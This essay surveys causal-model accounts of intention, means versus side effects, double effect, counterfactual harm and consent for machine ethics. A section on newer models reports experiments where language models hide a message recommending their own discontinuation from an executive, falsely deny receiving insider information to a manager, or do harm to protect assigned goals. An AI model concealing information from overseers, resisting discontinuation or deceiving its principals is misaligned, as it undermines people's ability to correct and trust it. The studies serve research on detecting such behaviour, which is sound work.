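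However, the verdict can depend on which things have their own variables. Suppose the agent on the looped track slightly enjoys pulling levers, so that pulling adds 0.1 instead of subtracting 0.1. Pulling now scores −0.9. Not pulling would still score −1 if the hit were certain, so the agent no longer counts as intending to hit the man. But enjoying the lever can't make the hit unintended. Giving the enjoyment its own variable restores the correct verdict, because if both the hit and the enjoyment were guaranteed, not pulling would score −0.9, the same as pulling.

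Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem that Beckers pointed out to them. A student studies because good grades have a utility of 10 for her and will bring her a job that adds another 10. Studying subtracts 1. If she were sure to get the grades anyway, the job would follow and she would not study, so she intends the grades. If only the job were certain, she would still study for the grades, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by separating the grades from the sense of accomplishment that she values in them, so that she intends the job too.

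A program cannot directly use intended outcomes in place of Lindner and Bentzen's handwritten goals, because intended outcomes include means as well as ends. When Bob gives Alice flowers to please Celia, he intends Alice's happiness whether he cares about Alice or only about Celia. But if his utility rises with Alice's happiness even when Celia's stays the same, Alice's happiness is one of his ends. This test identifies the ends that the Kantian model left to the modeller to specify, but it requires knowing Bob's utilities.

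### The closeness problem

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that the one-variable model of the loop is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the closeness problem. According to Chyrowicz (2023, *Niebezpieczne związki*), Philippa Foot raised it in her article on abortion and double effect. Stuchlik (2021, *The Closeness Problem*) explains that people can describe their intentions so finely that in nearly every situation they need not intend harm. A killer, for example, can say that he only wanted his victim to appear dead. Pruss, in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, imagines someone who sets out to kill the first mammal he sees at the zoo. The mammal turns out to be a human, and he says that he intended to kill a mammal and not a human.

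McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intended means are defined this narrowly. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, begins with a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

A causal model makes the problem worse in one respect. Suppose the agent on the looped track thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the man will survive being hit. The hit and the death now need separate variables, so the agent doesn't intend the death, even though it considers the death 99.9 per cent certain. As a result, an agent with a more detailed model of the world will tend to intend fewer harms than one with a cruder model, even when both do the same thing for the same reasons.

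The Kantian test has a similar weakness, since its verdict depends on where the modeller records the harm. When *hit* and *dies* are separate variables, the rule under Reading 1 permits pulling the lever if harm to the man is recorded only under *dies*, but forbids it if harm is also recorded under *hit*.

One reply is to treat a harm as intended if it is close enough to the intended means, but Stuchlik says it is extremely difficult to specify how close is too close. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes a rough legal solution, which is that courts can treat a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it intends, in this "oblique" sense, to kill the passengers. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds such side effects to definitions like Halpern and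 Kleiman-Weiner's. The extended definition counts the death of the man on the loop as intended, but it also counts the death of the man on the ordinary side track, which is just as certain. It therefore can't separate a means from a side effect, though it may be a good rule for murder trials.

Pruss replies by looking at how an agent accomplishes a plan. The killer at the zoo accomplishes his plan by killing a human being, however he described the act to himself. This seems right for the zoo case but is less clear for the loop case, where the collision accomplishes the plan and the death comes after it. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney looks instead to the everyday concept of intention and asks how far it supports a consistent use of the doctrine.

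Quinn's reply fits the causal models best. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and whether the victim suffers harm partly as a result. The harm itself need not be useful or intended. The agent deliberately involves the man in both models of the loop but not on the ordinary track, so it no longer matters whether the model uses one variable or two. Kant's rule is also about using people rather than intending to harm them, so a Kantian program could reasonably look for intended events that involve a person's body or actions.

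A drawback of Quinn's account is that it counts more acts as suspect. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades deliberately involves himself in something that kills him, yet most people admire him. Defenders of double effect used to say that he merely foresees his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they need another explanation if they accept Quinn's account. It also reports that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged.

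### Intending only what one can cause

Ward and colleagues accept most of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first step, which identifies the variables an agent wants to affect, but object to the second, which selects the best possible value. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains when the user keeps watching. It can show what the user likes or something addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm, but it can do nothing to cause this. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition selects the best value, it wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend to keep an awake user watching.

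The revised definition applies to policies, which are rules for choosing an action from what the agent observes, and it considers each context separately. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a context if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome belongs to some set of outcomes that the agent's policy produces, and the context belongs to the set of contexts chosen for that outcome.
2. If those outcomes were certain in those contexts, some alternative policy would be at least as good as the agent's policy actually is.
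3. No smaller set of outcomes or contexts would be enough.

When the user is asleep, the video plays no matter what the algorithm recommended, so guaranteeing that it plays adds nothing, and the third condition removes that context. When the user is awake, the guarantee can make a difference, so the algorithm can intentionally cause the user to watch. The definition depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to murder his uncle is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. He doesn't intentionally cause the death, because in his own model the pedestrian is someone else.

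Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own causal model. They infer that an agent never intentionally causes something that would have happened whatever it did. The inference fails in Frankfurt's case, where Jones poisons Smith, but Black would otherwise have got Jones to shoot Smith. Suppose Jones knows what Black would do, gains 10 units of utility from Smith's death, and loses 1 unit if he uses a gun.

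| Certain anyway | Value to Jones of not poisoning |
|---|---|
| nothing | 9 (he shoots Smith) |
| Smith dies | 9 (he still shoots) |
| Jones does not shoot | 0 (Smith lives) |
| Smith dies and Jones does not shoot | 10 |

Poisoning Smith is worth 10, so the alternative is as good only in the last row. Under the revised definition, Jones therefore intentionally causes the death, although Smith would have died anyway. This is surely the right result, since Jones means to kill Smith and does so. The theorem also still holds, because the poisoning remains an actual cause of the death.

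### A test on the diagram

Ward and colleagues also give a test that needs no numbers. It uses a graph with arrows from each variable, including the agent's decision, to the variables that depend on it directly, one of which is the agent's utility. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if some path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well, a path runs from the fire through the insurance money to his utility. If he doesn't care about the car, no path runs from the car to his utility, so he can't have intended to destroy it.

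A path shows only that intention is possible. Ward and colleagues prove that, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended, but other choices may not. If Bob is sorry about Alice's car, an arrow leads from the car to his utility, so the diagram no longer rules out that he meant to destroy it. The same happens in the ordinary trolley case, because the man's death lowers the agent's utility. The test can therefore rule out intended harm when an agent is indifferent to the people it harms, but not when it cares about them. The same paths also show when an agent may have an incentive to influence someone.

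### Inferring intention from behaviour

All these definitions require knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, which are hard to infer from a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would have had this effect, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with their main definition if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

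They first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin moved, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

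Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit, stopping if the user mentioned a banana but continuing if the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get them to say "monkey", so it pursued the means as well as the end.

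In another trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Because it refused once the user was certain to have the knowledge, the test implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, like the driver who didn't recognize his uncle. Or it may have recognized them, but the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, they allow that it may have intended to teach him.

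An intervention on a language model is usually a sentence, and the model may react to any part of it. As a control, the researchers could add a sentence that names the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user.

### Tests on newer models

The largest related experiment is the UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models in 11 simulated settings where a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one setting, an assistant could keep a chief executive from seeing a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the settings, including whether the act would achieve its intended outcome. An agent that acts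 for the sake of an outcome should be less likely to do something that can't achieve it.

This feature had only small effects. Telling a model to pursue a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, had much larger ones. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the misbehaviour, and that the models responded more to whatever was prominent in the story. But the researchers don't know whether the models understood when an act would be useless, which the researchers often described more subtly than the goal conflicts. The most capable models they tested were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the results may not hold for the latest models.

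Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two smaller models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had used inside information and was asked whether it had received any. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured a false "No" before it produced an answer. This avoids a weakness of the GPT-4 trials, where answers could differ even if the situation stayed the same, because a language model picks its words partly at random.

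If a model intends to keep its manager ignorant, it has no reason to lie once the manager knows. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. But for positively worded questions the differences were 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and for negatively worded ones they were only 8 and 1. An intention to mislead the manager should not depend so much on phrasing.

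Shkolnikov also told the models to maximize returns. With positive wording, this instruction increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits and by 3 points when concealment lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been concealing for the sake of profit, the instruction should have reduced both models' preference for concealment when it lost the profits. This comparison was exploratory, because checks of whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below the required standard.

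Shkolnikov concludes that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism would not show that the objective belongs to the model, since the objective could come from the prompt or the training data. That matters for whether the model is an agent in its own right, but it matters less for telling a means from a side effect, because a hired killer intends the victim's death even though the client supplied the objective.

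Another approach is to estimate a model's preferences and then apply the definition to them. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, had models choose between losing a goal and doing harm to preserve it. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm had additive effects on the probabilities of the models' answers, much like the utilities in the trolley table. But fictional context changed these preferences, so estimates from one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

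*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a different measure for autonomous agents, an "intention quotient", which compares how likely the agent's policy makes an outcome with how likely the agent could have made it. In the trolley case, pulling the lever makes the man's death as likely as possible on both tracks, so the quotient alone would not separate a means from a side effect. The method also generates similar scenarios to collect more evidence. One with an extra, empty track could help, because an agent that did not want to hit the man would use it.

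All these behavioural tests assume something about the agent. We can infer a dog's beliefs from its behaviour because we have a fair idea of what dogs want, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are much less sure what language models want, if anything. Language models also do not reliably meet Ward and colleagues' condition that the agent behaves optimally. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models do not fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. A model may therefore fail to adapt even though it intended the outcome.

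Some researchers want to look inside the models as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's moves in a grid world with probes of its internal representations. But Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs and intentions inside language models are too fragile, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. In the translation case, a reliable probe could show whether GPT-4 had recognized the instructions before the user named the explosive, which its first answer doesn't reveal.

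## Harm and the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the main rival to Kant's rule about means. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's argument that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence without intending the death. Kant's rule forbids merely using people, whether or not the use hurts them. Double effect forbids harm as an end or a means but sometimes allows it as a side effect. Each rule therefore forbids some acts that the other permits.

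### Two formal versions

Martin Mose Bentzen formalized double effect in 2016, and Lindner and colleagues built a version into the HERA library the following year. Their models give each action and consequence a numerical utility, and the modeller lists what the agent intends. An action is permissible if five conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends nothing bad.
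3. The agent intends something good.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than zero.

In one example, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health a utility of 5, so a utilitarian would permit the lie. Double effect forbids it because the false belief is a bad effect used as a means of getting him to exercise. (If the modeller gives the lie itself a negative utility, the lie fails the first condition instead.) The Kantian test would permit the lie because the robot's goal benefits Mr. Smith, the person it uses as a means.

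The rule's verdict is less convincing in the case of a boat that is about to sink under the weight of four people. The rule permits the crew to save three by throwing the heaviest overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, since he would have drowned with the others. Under Halpern's definition of actual cause, the throw would be a cause, because the man survives if we undo the throw while holding fixed that the boat stays afloat. The rule would still permit the throw, because the others' survival does not depend on his death in the model. They survive because he is out of the boat, and the model has no variable for that.

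In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalized the doctrine in a logic that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do, and how events change the world over time. An action complies if no obligation forbids it, its net utility exceeds a chosen threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They also gave an informal condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform a harmful action at all, but left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

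Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program tests whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every statement that mentions the people and objects involved in the first effect, then checking whether the second still follows. They tried this on two scenarios in which a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley onto a track where it will kill a third person, and in the other, the agent can push the third person in front of it. Without the statements about the third person, the switch still saves the two but the push does not, so the program permits the switch and forbids the push. Checking this condition took about half a second for the switch and a twentieth of a second for the push.

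Deleting the victim resembles asking, as Quinn does, whether the agent would lose anything if the victim were absent. It also avoids part of the closeness problem. On the looped track, deleting the man removes both the collision and the death, so the agent cannot excuse itself by saying it needed only the collision.

However, the method gives the wrong answer when both effects involve the same person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is less intuitive when the effects share an object, and in medicine they nearly always do. Suppose a vaccine gives Ann a sore arm and, later, immunity. Deleting every statement about Ann also removes her immunity, so the sore arm counts as a means to it and the rule forbids the vaccination.

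The program also models intention in a limited way. It infers that the agent intends to save the two people because the agent knows the situation and believes it ought to save them, an obligation the researchers supplied by hand. The program therefore does not count the third person's death as intended even when the agent pushes him, so the push fails only the condition about means.

This matters for the doctrine of triple effect, which Frances Kamm proposed to permit some harms used as a means, provided the agent does not intend them. Dropping the means condition turns Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rule into a version of triple effect, which would permit the push. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention would prevent this by counting the harm as intended, because an agent who was sure that the trolley would hit the man anyway would have no reason to push him.

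Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that utilities alone do not reveal intentions. They imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it, so only the other complies with double effect. They conclude that nobody can verify compliance from a system's actions alone.

### The two rules compared

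The table applies Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect and the Kantian test under Reading 1 to four cases.

| Case | Double effect | Kantian test |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has a leg removed to survive | forbidden: losing the leg is bad, and it saves him | permitted: Bob uses himself, but the goal benefits him |
| Bob gives Alice flowers to please Celia | permitted: the gift has no bad effects | forbidden: Alice's happiness is a means, and no goal benefits her |
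| Ordinary trolley | permitted: the death does not help to save the five, and their lives outweigh it | permitted: the man is not a means, and the goals benefit the five |
| Looped track | forbidden: hitting the man is bad, and it saves the five | forbidden: hitting the man is a means, and no goal benefits him |

Some of these verdicts depend on how the modeller records the harm. If the amputation itself has a negative utility, it fails the first condition of double effect rather than the fourth. In the loop case, double effect has the same weakness as the Kantian test, because it permits pulling the lever if the modeller counts only the man's death as bad and represents the death and the collision as separate variables. Under Reading 2, only the Kantian verdict on the ordinary trolley case would change.

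Lindner and Bentzen point out that double effect, taken strictly, never allows a bad means, even when it benefits the person who suffers it. Few people would accept that life-saving surgery is wrong for this reason. A defender of the doctrine could reply that the surgery does not harm the patient, who would otherwise have died, but whether that reply works depends on how harm is defined.

### Defining harm

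On the simplest account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley argued that this account faces apparently fatal counterexamples and called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble". In one of his cases, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. The heart attack surely harmed him, but he would have been no better off without it. In another well-known case, Batman keeps golf clubs he had thought of giving to Robin. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him.

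Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with these cases by combining actual causation with a default, which is a level of utility that the modeller chooses as the standard for comparison. An event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's outcome is worse than the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

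The heart attack meets the second condition because Batman survives if we remove it while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. The heart attack also meets the first condition if the default is being alive. Robin's case depends on what he could expect. If the default is having no new clubs, Batman does not harm him. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default may be getting them, in which case Batman does harm him. A diner who leaves no tip may similarly harm a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

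Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for "strict" harm: the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. They illustrate it with a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. Hitting the fence causes the injury because, holding fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt if it had not steered into the fence. If the default is being unhurt, the car therefore harms Bob, but it does not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse.

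Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and "alert Bob" is added to the car's options, the harm becomes strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but in their model it is a disagreement about which options to include.

Amputation has the same structure as the crash into the fence. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he lives with both legs, 0.5 if he lives with one and 0 if he dies of an infection. With a default of 1, removing the leg harms him, because if the surgeon had not operated and the infection had still not spread, he would have lived with both legs. But it does not strictly harm him, because without the operation he would have died. A version of double effect that counted only strict harms would therefore permit the amputation. It would still forbid the loop, because the man would have been unhurt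 if the agent had left the lever alone.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A program that compares options also needs to estimate how much harm each is likely to do. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures this by comparing an action with a default action. For each possible outcome, it compares how well off the person is with how well off they would have been under the default action. Any shortfall counts as harm and any gain as benefit, and each is averaged across outcomes, weighted by probability.

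Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but the researchers report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10 per cent of patients.

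Beckers, Chockler and Halpern get different numbers in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They take the lower of two values, the default and the better outcome that the alternative would have brought, and measure harm as how far the actual outcome falls below it. Their default is being cured, and they compare each option with all the others. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, so it harms 20 per cent of patients. Twenty per cent of patients also die after Treatment 1, and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, so Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent.

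| Option | Recover | Harmed (Richens and colleagues) | Harmed (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

The 46 per cent comes from the same method. Half of untreated patients die, and if the effects of the two treatments are independent, at least one treatment would have saved 92 per cent of those who die, or 46 per cent of all untreated patients.

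The last row shows why Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default. With that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a doctor who wanted only to minimize harm would rather do nothing than give Treatment 2.

But Richens and colleagues' rule weighs harm against benefit. It subtracts λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ expresses how strongly the agent wants to avoid causing harm. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so doing nothing is better only if λ is greater than 3. This is a good reply if λ is small, but Richens and colleagues consider a fairly large λ appropriate in medicine, and at λ = 10 Treatment 2 scores −0.2.

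They applied the rule to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using λ values of 10 and 100 and a dose of zero as the default. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best daily dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. They also found that a dose with 2 per cent less effect on symptoms could cause 90 per cent less harm.

### Who chooses the default?

Richens and colleagues let the default action depend on the question. If a doctor neglects a duty to give Treatment 1, we should compare the result with what would have happened under Treatment 1. If a passer-by with no such duty does nothing, the default is also to do nothing, so the passer-by has harmed nobody.

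Beckers and colleagues object that, on Richens and colleagues' account, an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. Prescribing that drug seems to be the default action, so the account implies that the doctor did not harm the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that measuring the harm done by the drug itself requires comparing it with giving no drug.

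A default utility has its own problems. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. If the officer swims out, one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier, and if the officer stays, another will. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt, so the officer's decision to stay is an actual cause of the soldier's death. If the default is being alive, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although no decision could have saved him. The condition for strict harm does not avoid this result, because swimming out would have been equally bad, not worse.

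Richens and colleagues avoid this result by comparing whole outcomes, but that makes cases like Batman's heart attack harder to handle. For those cases, they let the modeller count only the effects that occur along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller another way to adjust the answer.

Two cases from Richens and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of paths. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob just before Eve would have stolen two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. The equations are the same, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first case. Richens and colleagues ignore Eve's response when judging the theft and include it when judging the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture. This makes sense, but it means that their measure of harm sometimes depends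 on the agent's intentions. Anyone applying a double effect rule with this measure would then need to know those intentions even to decide what counts as harm.

Beckers and colleagues regard room for disagreement over defaults as a strength of their account. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be disagreeing about the right default, and the model makes this explicit. But a machine has to act on one default, and choosing it can settle the moral question in advance.

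Beckers and colleagues discuss forced organ donation, in which a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, to save five patients who need transplants. They set the default as everyone continuing in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. The second conclusion holds only if the patients' default is that they die. If their default is to remain ill but alive, leaving Billy alone causes five outcomes worse than the default, so Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm implies that it harms five people.

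### Should doctors count counterfactual harm?

Some statisticians think harm in this sense should not affect treatment decisions. According to Beckers and colleagues, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat patients if treatment raises their average chance of recovery. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to take account of the probability that a patient would die if treated but recover if not. Beckers and colleagues show that the standard rule is the special case of Mueller and Pearl's approach in which harms and benefits have equal weight.

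Trials cannot measure this probability, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of Treatment 2 would show that 80 per cent recover with it and 50 per cent without it. The 20 per cent who die with the treatment might all have died anyway, or might all have recovered without it, so the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. The figure of 10 per cent comes from an assumption about how the treatment works.

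Richens and colleagues agree that outcome data cannot determine how much harm a treatment causes without a causal model, but they note that an upper limit can be calculated even when the model is unknown. For Treatment 2 that limit is 20 per cent. A trial of Treatment 1 would give the same limit, so a doctor with only the trial results would have no reason to prefer either treatment. To prefer Treatment 1, the doctor would need to know that it never makes anyone worse off.

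They also prove that the problem extends beyond medicine. Under mild assumptions about what people want, for any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which an agent pursuing that objective will do needless harm, even if it retrains in the new environment. The theorem does not establish how likely such changes are.

A deeper objection is that a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer Treatment 1, since the chance of survival is the same. Richens and colleagues answer that deaths caused by a doctor differ ethically from deaths caused by a disease. This will appeal to people who already think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

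Counting harm does not replace a rule about means. The man on the side track dies whether or not his body stops the trolley, so both definitions assign him the same harm on the ordinary track and on the loop.

### What people judge

People's judgements often fit the doctrine of double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which participants' choices in a series of trolley problems followed the doctrine regardless of their background or the order of the problems. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a model in which people infer what an agent intended and use that to decide whether the act was permissible.

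In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues studied how hard people find moral dilemmas. They expected a dilemma to be harder when acting hurts someone who would otherwise be safe, as in the ordinary trolley case. In the boat case, by contrast, the heaviest man dies whatever the crew does, so throwing him overboard leaves nobody worse off.

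Sixty people recruited online saw three pairs of dilemmas and chose the harder decision in each pair, bearing in mind that they should aim to save lives. In the third dilemma, a pregnant woman will die if doctors save her triplets, and the triplets will die if the doctors do not. This dilemma has the same causal structure as the ordinary trolley case.

| Pair | Participants who chose each as harder |
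|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 and 16 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated how much more difficult their chosen dilemma was, from 0 to 100, but the researchers found no significant differences in these ratings. In the trolley and boat pair, for example, the average rating was 50 among those who chose the trolley and 44 among those who chose the boat.

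The choices fit the prediction, but the boat story was the only dilemma of the easier type, so something else about it could explain the result. The instruction to aim at saving lives may also have made the boat seem easier, since throwing the man overboard saves three people and nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. Even so, most participants found it easier to decide about throwing a man into the sea than about pulling a switch, although only throwing the man uses someone's body to save the others. How hard a choice feels may therefore depend more on whether it leaves someone worse off than on whether it uses them.

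## Consent and deception

A surgeon removes a kidney from a woman who has volunteered to give it to a stranger, and another from a woman who thinks he is taking out her appendix. Each kidney saves a patient's life. Most people would say that the surgeon wrongs only the second woman. But the two operations have the same causal structure, the same goal and the same physical effects, so a test that uses only causes, goals and harms can't distinguish them. The Kantian test under Reading 1 forbids both, because each woman is a means to a goal that does not benefit her. Double effect, as Lindner and colleagues formalized it, also forbids both, because losing a kidney is bad and is the means of saving the patient.

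As Korsgaard explains in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, consent requires knowledge, which lies take away, and power, which force takes away. A causal model can represent both conditions.

### Changing what the person knows

In the false promise case, we can add a variable, *aliceKnows*, which is true if Alice knows that Bob will not repay her. She lends only if she does not know:

- lends := ask and not aliceKnows
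- bobKeepsMoney := lends

Bob asks Alice for a $100 loan, Alice doesn't know, and he gets the money. If an intervention sets *aliceKnows* to true and leaves his request unchanged, Alice doesn't lend him the money and his plan fails. Her ignorance is therefore a but-for cause of Bob achieving his goal.

In the taxi example, let *driverKnows* be true if the driver knows that the passenger only wants to reach the station and doesn't care whether the driver earns a living. The driver wants the fare, so the equation is *drives := hail and willPay*. Setting *driverKnows* to true doesn't change *drives*, so the plan still works.

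This test is an illustration built from O'Neill's and Korsgaard's argument that nobody can consent to a false promise. Neither of them put the argument in the form of a causal model. It gives sensible answers in several of the earlier cases:

| Use | If the person knew the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob borrows from Alice on a false promise | she would not lend | fails |
| A passenger takes a taxi | the driver would still drive | passes |
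| A man steps behind a stranger to avoid a bullet | the stranger would move | fails |
| A man steps behind a stranger to avoid the sun | the stranger would probably stay | passes |
| Lost hikers secretly follow a man down a mountain | he would still walk down | passes |
| A care robot lies to Mr. Smith to make him exercise | he would not exercise | fails |

The Kantian test permitted the robot's lie, so the knowledge test adds something here.

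The test needs two refinements. Suppose Bob has told the same lie to Carol, who will lend him the money if Alice refuses. Setting *aliceKnows* to true no longer stops Bob from getting $100, for the same reason that the but-for test failed with Dora and Emil. The test should therefore check whether Alice would still contribute, not whether Bob reaches his goal.

The modeller also has to decide what the person should know. A taxi driver might refuse a passenger who supports a rival football club, but the passenger has no duty to mention it. Limiting the variable to how and for what purpose the agent is using the person would exclude football. But Bob could say that his finances are just as private, and nothing in the equations shows why he is wrong.

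### Harmless ignorance and unnecessary lies

Suppose Ann's friends invite her to a quiet dinner when thirty people are waiting to surprise her. The invitation wrongs nobody, but it fails O'Neill's and Korsgaard's condition because Ann could not be surprised if she knew the truth. *Respectful Lying* (2016) uses such invitations to argue that the condition is unworkable. It proposes that a lie can respect a person's autonomy when the truth would undermine her choices and the lie gets her what she would reasonably think she has most reason to choose.

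A modeller could add a variable for whether the person would endorse the plan if she knew everything about it. Ann would, and Alice would not. But Mr. Smith might be grateful for his better health, and the robot's lie would then pass this test. Korsgaard rejects lies told to competent adults for their own good. She holds that people have a right to run their own lives because the lives are theirs, whether or not they run them well. She would allow such a lie only where force would also be justified, as when someone is severely incapacitated. Read strictly, that standard seems to rule out Ann's invitation too, since her friends may not force her to go to a party. A more promising difference is that Ann has refused nothing, whereas the robot's lie bypasses Mr. Smith's decision if he has already refused to exercise.

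A liar can also pass the knowledge test. Suppose Alice would have given Bob the money even if she had known the truth, though Bob thinks she wouldn't have. Setting *aliceKnows* to true then makes no difference to the money, so Bob passes. Korsgaard points out that his promise still wrongs Alice. She compares him to someone who steals your voter registration card and votes for the candidate you would have chosen, which still takes the decision away from you.

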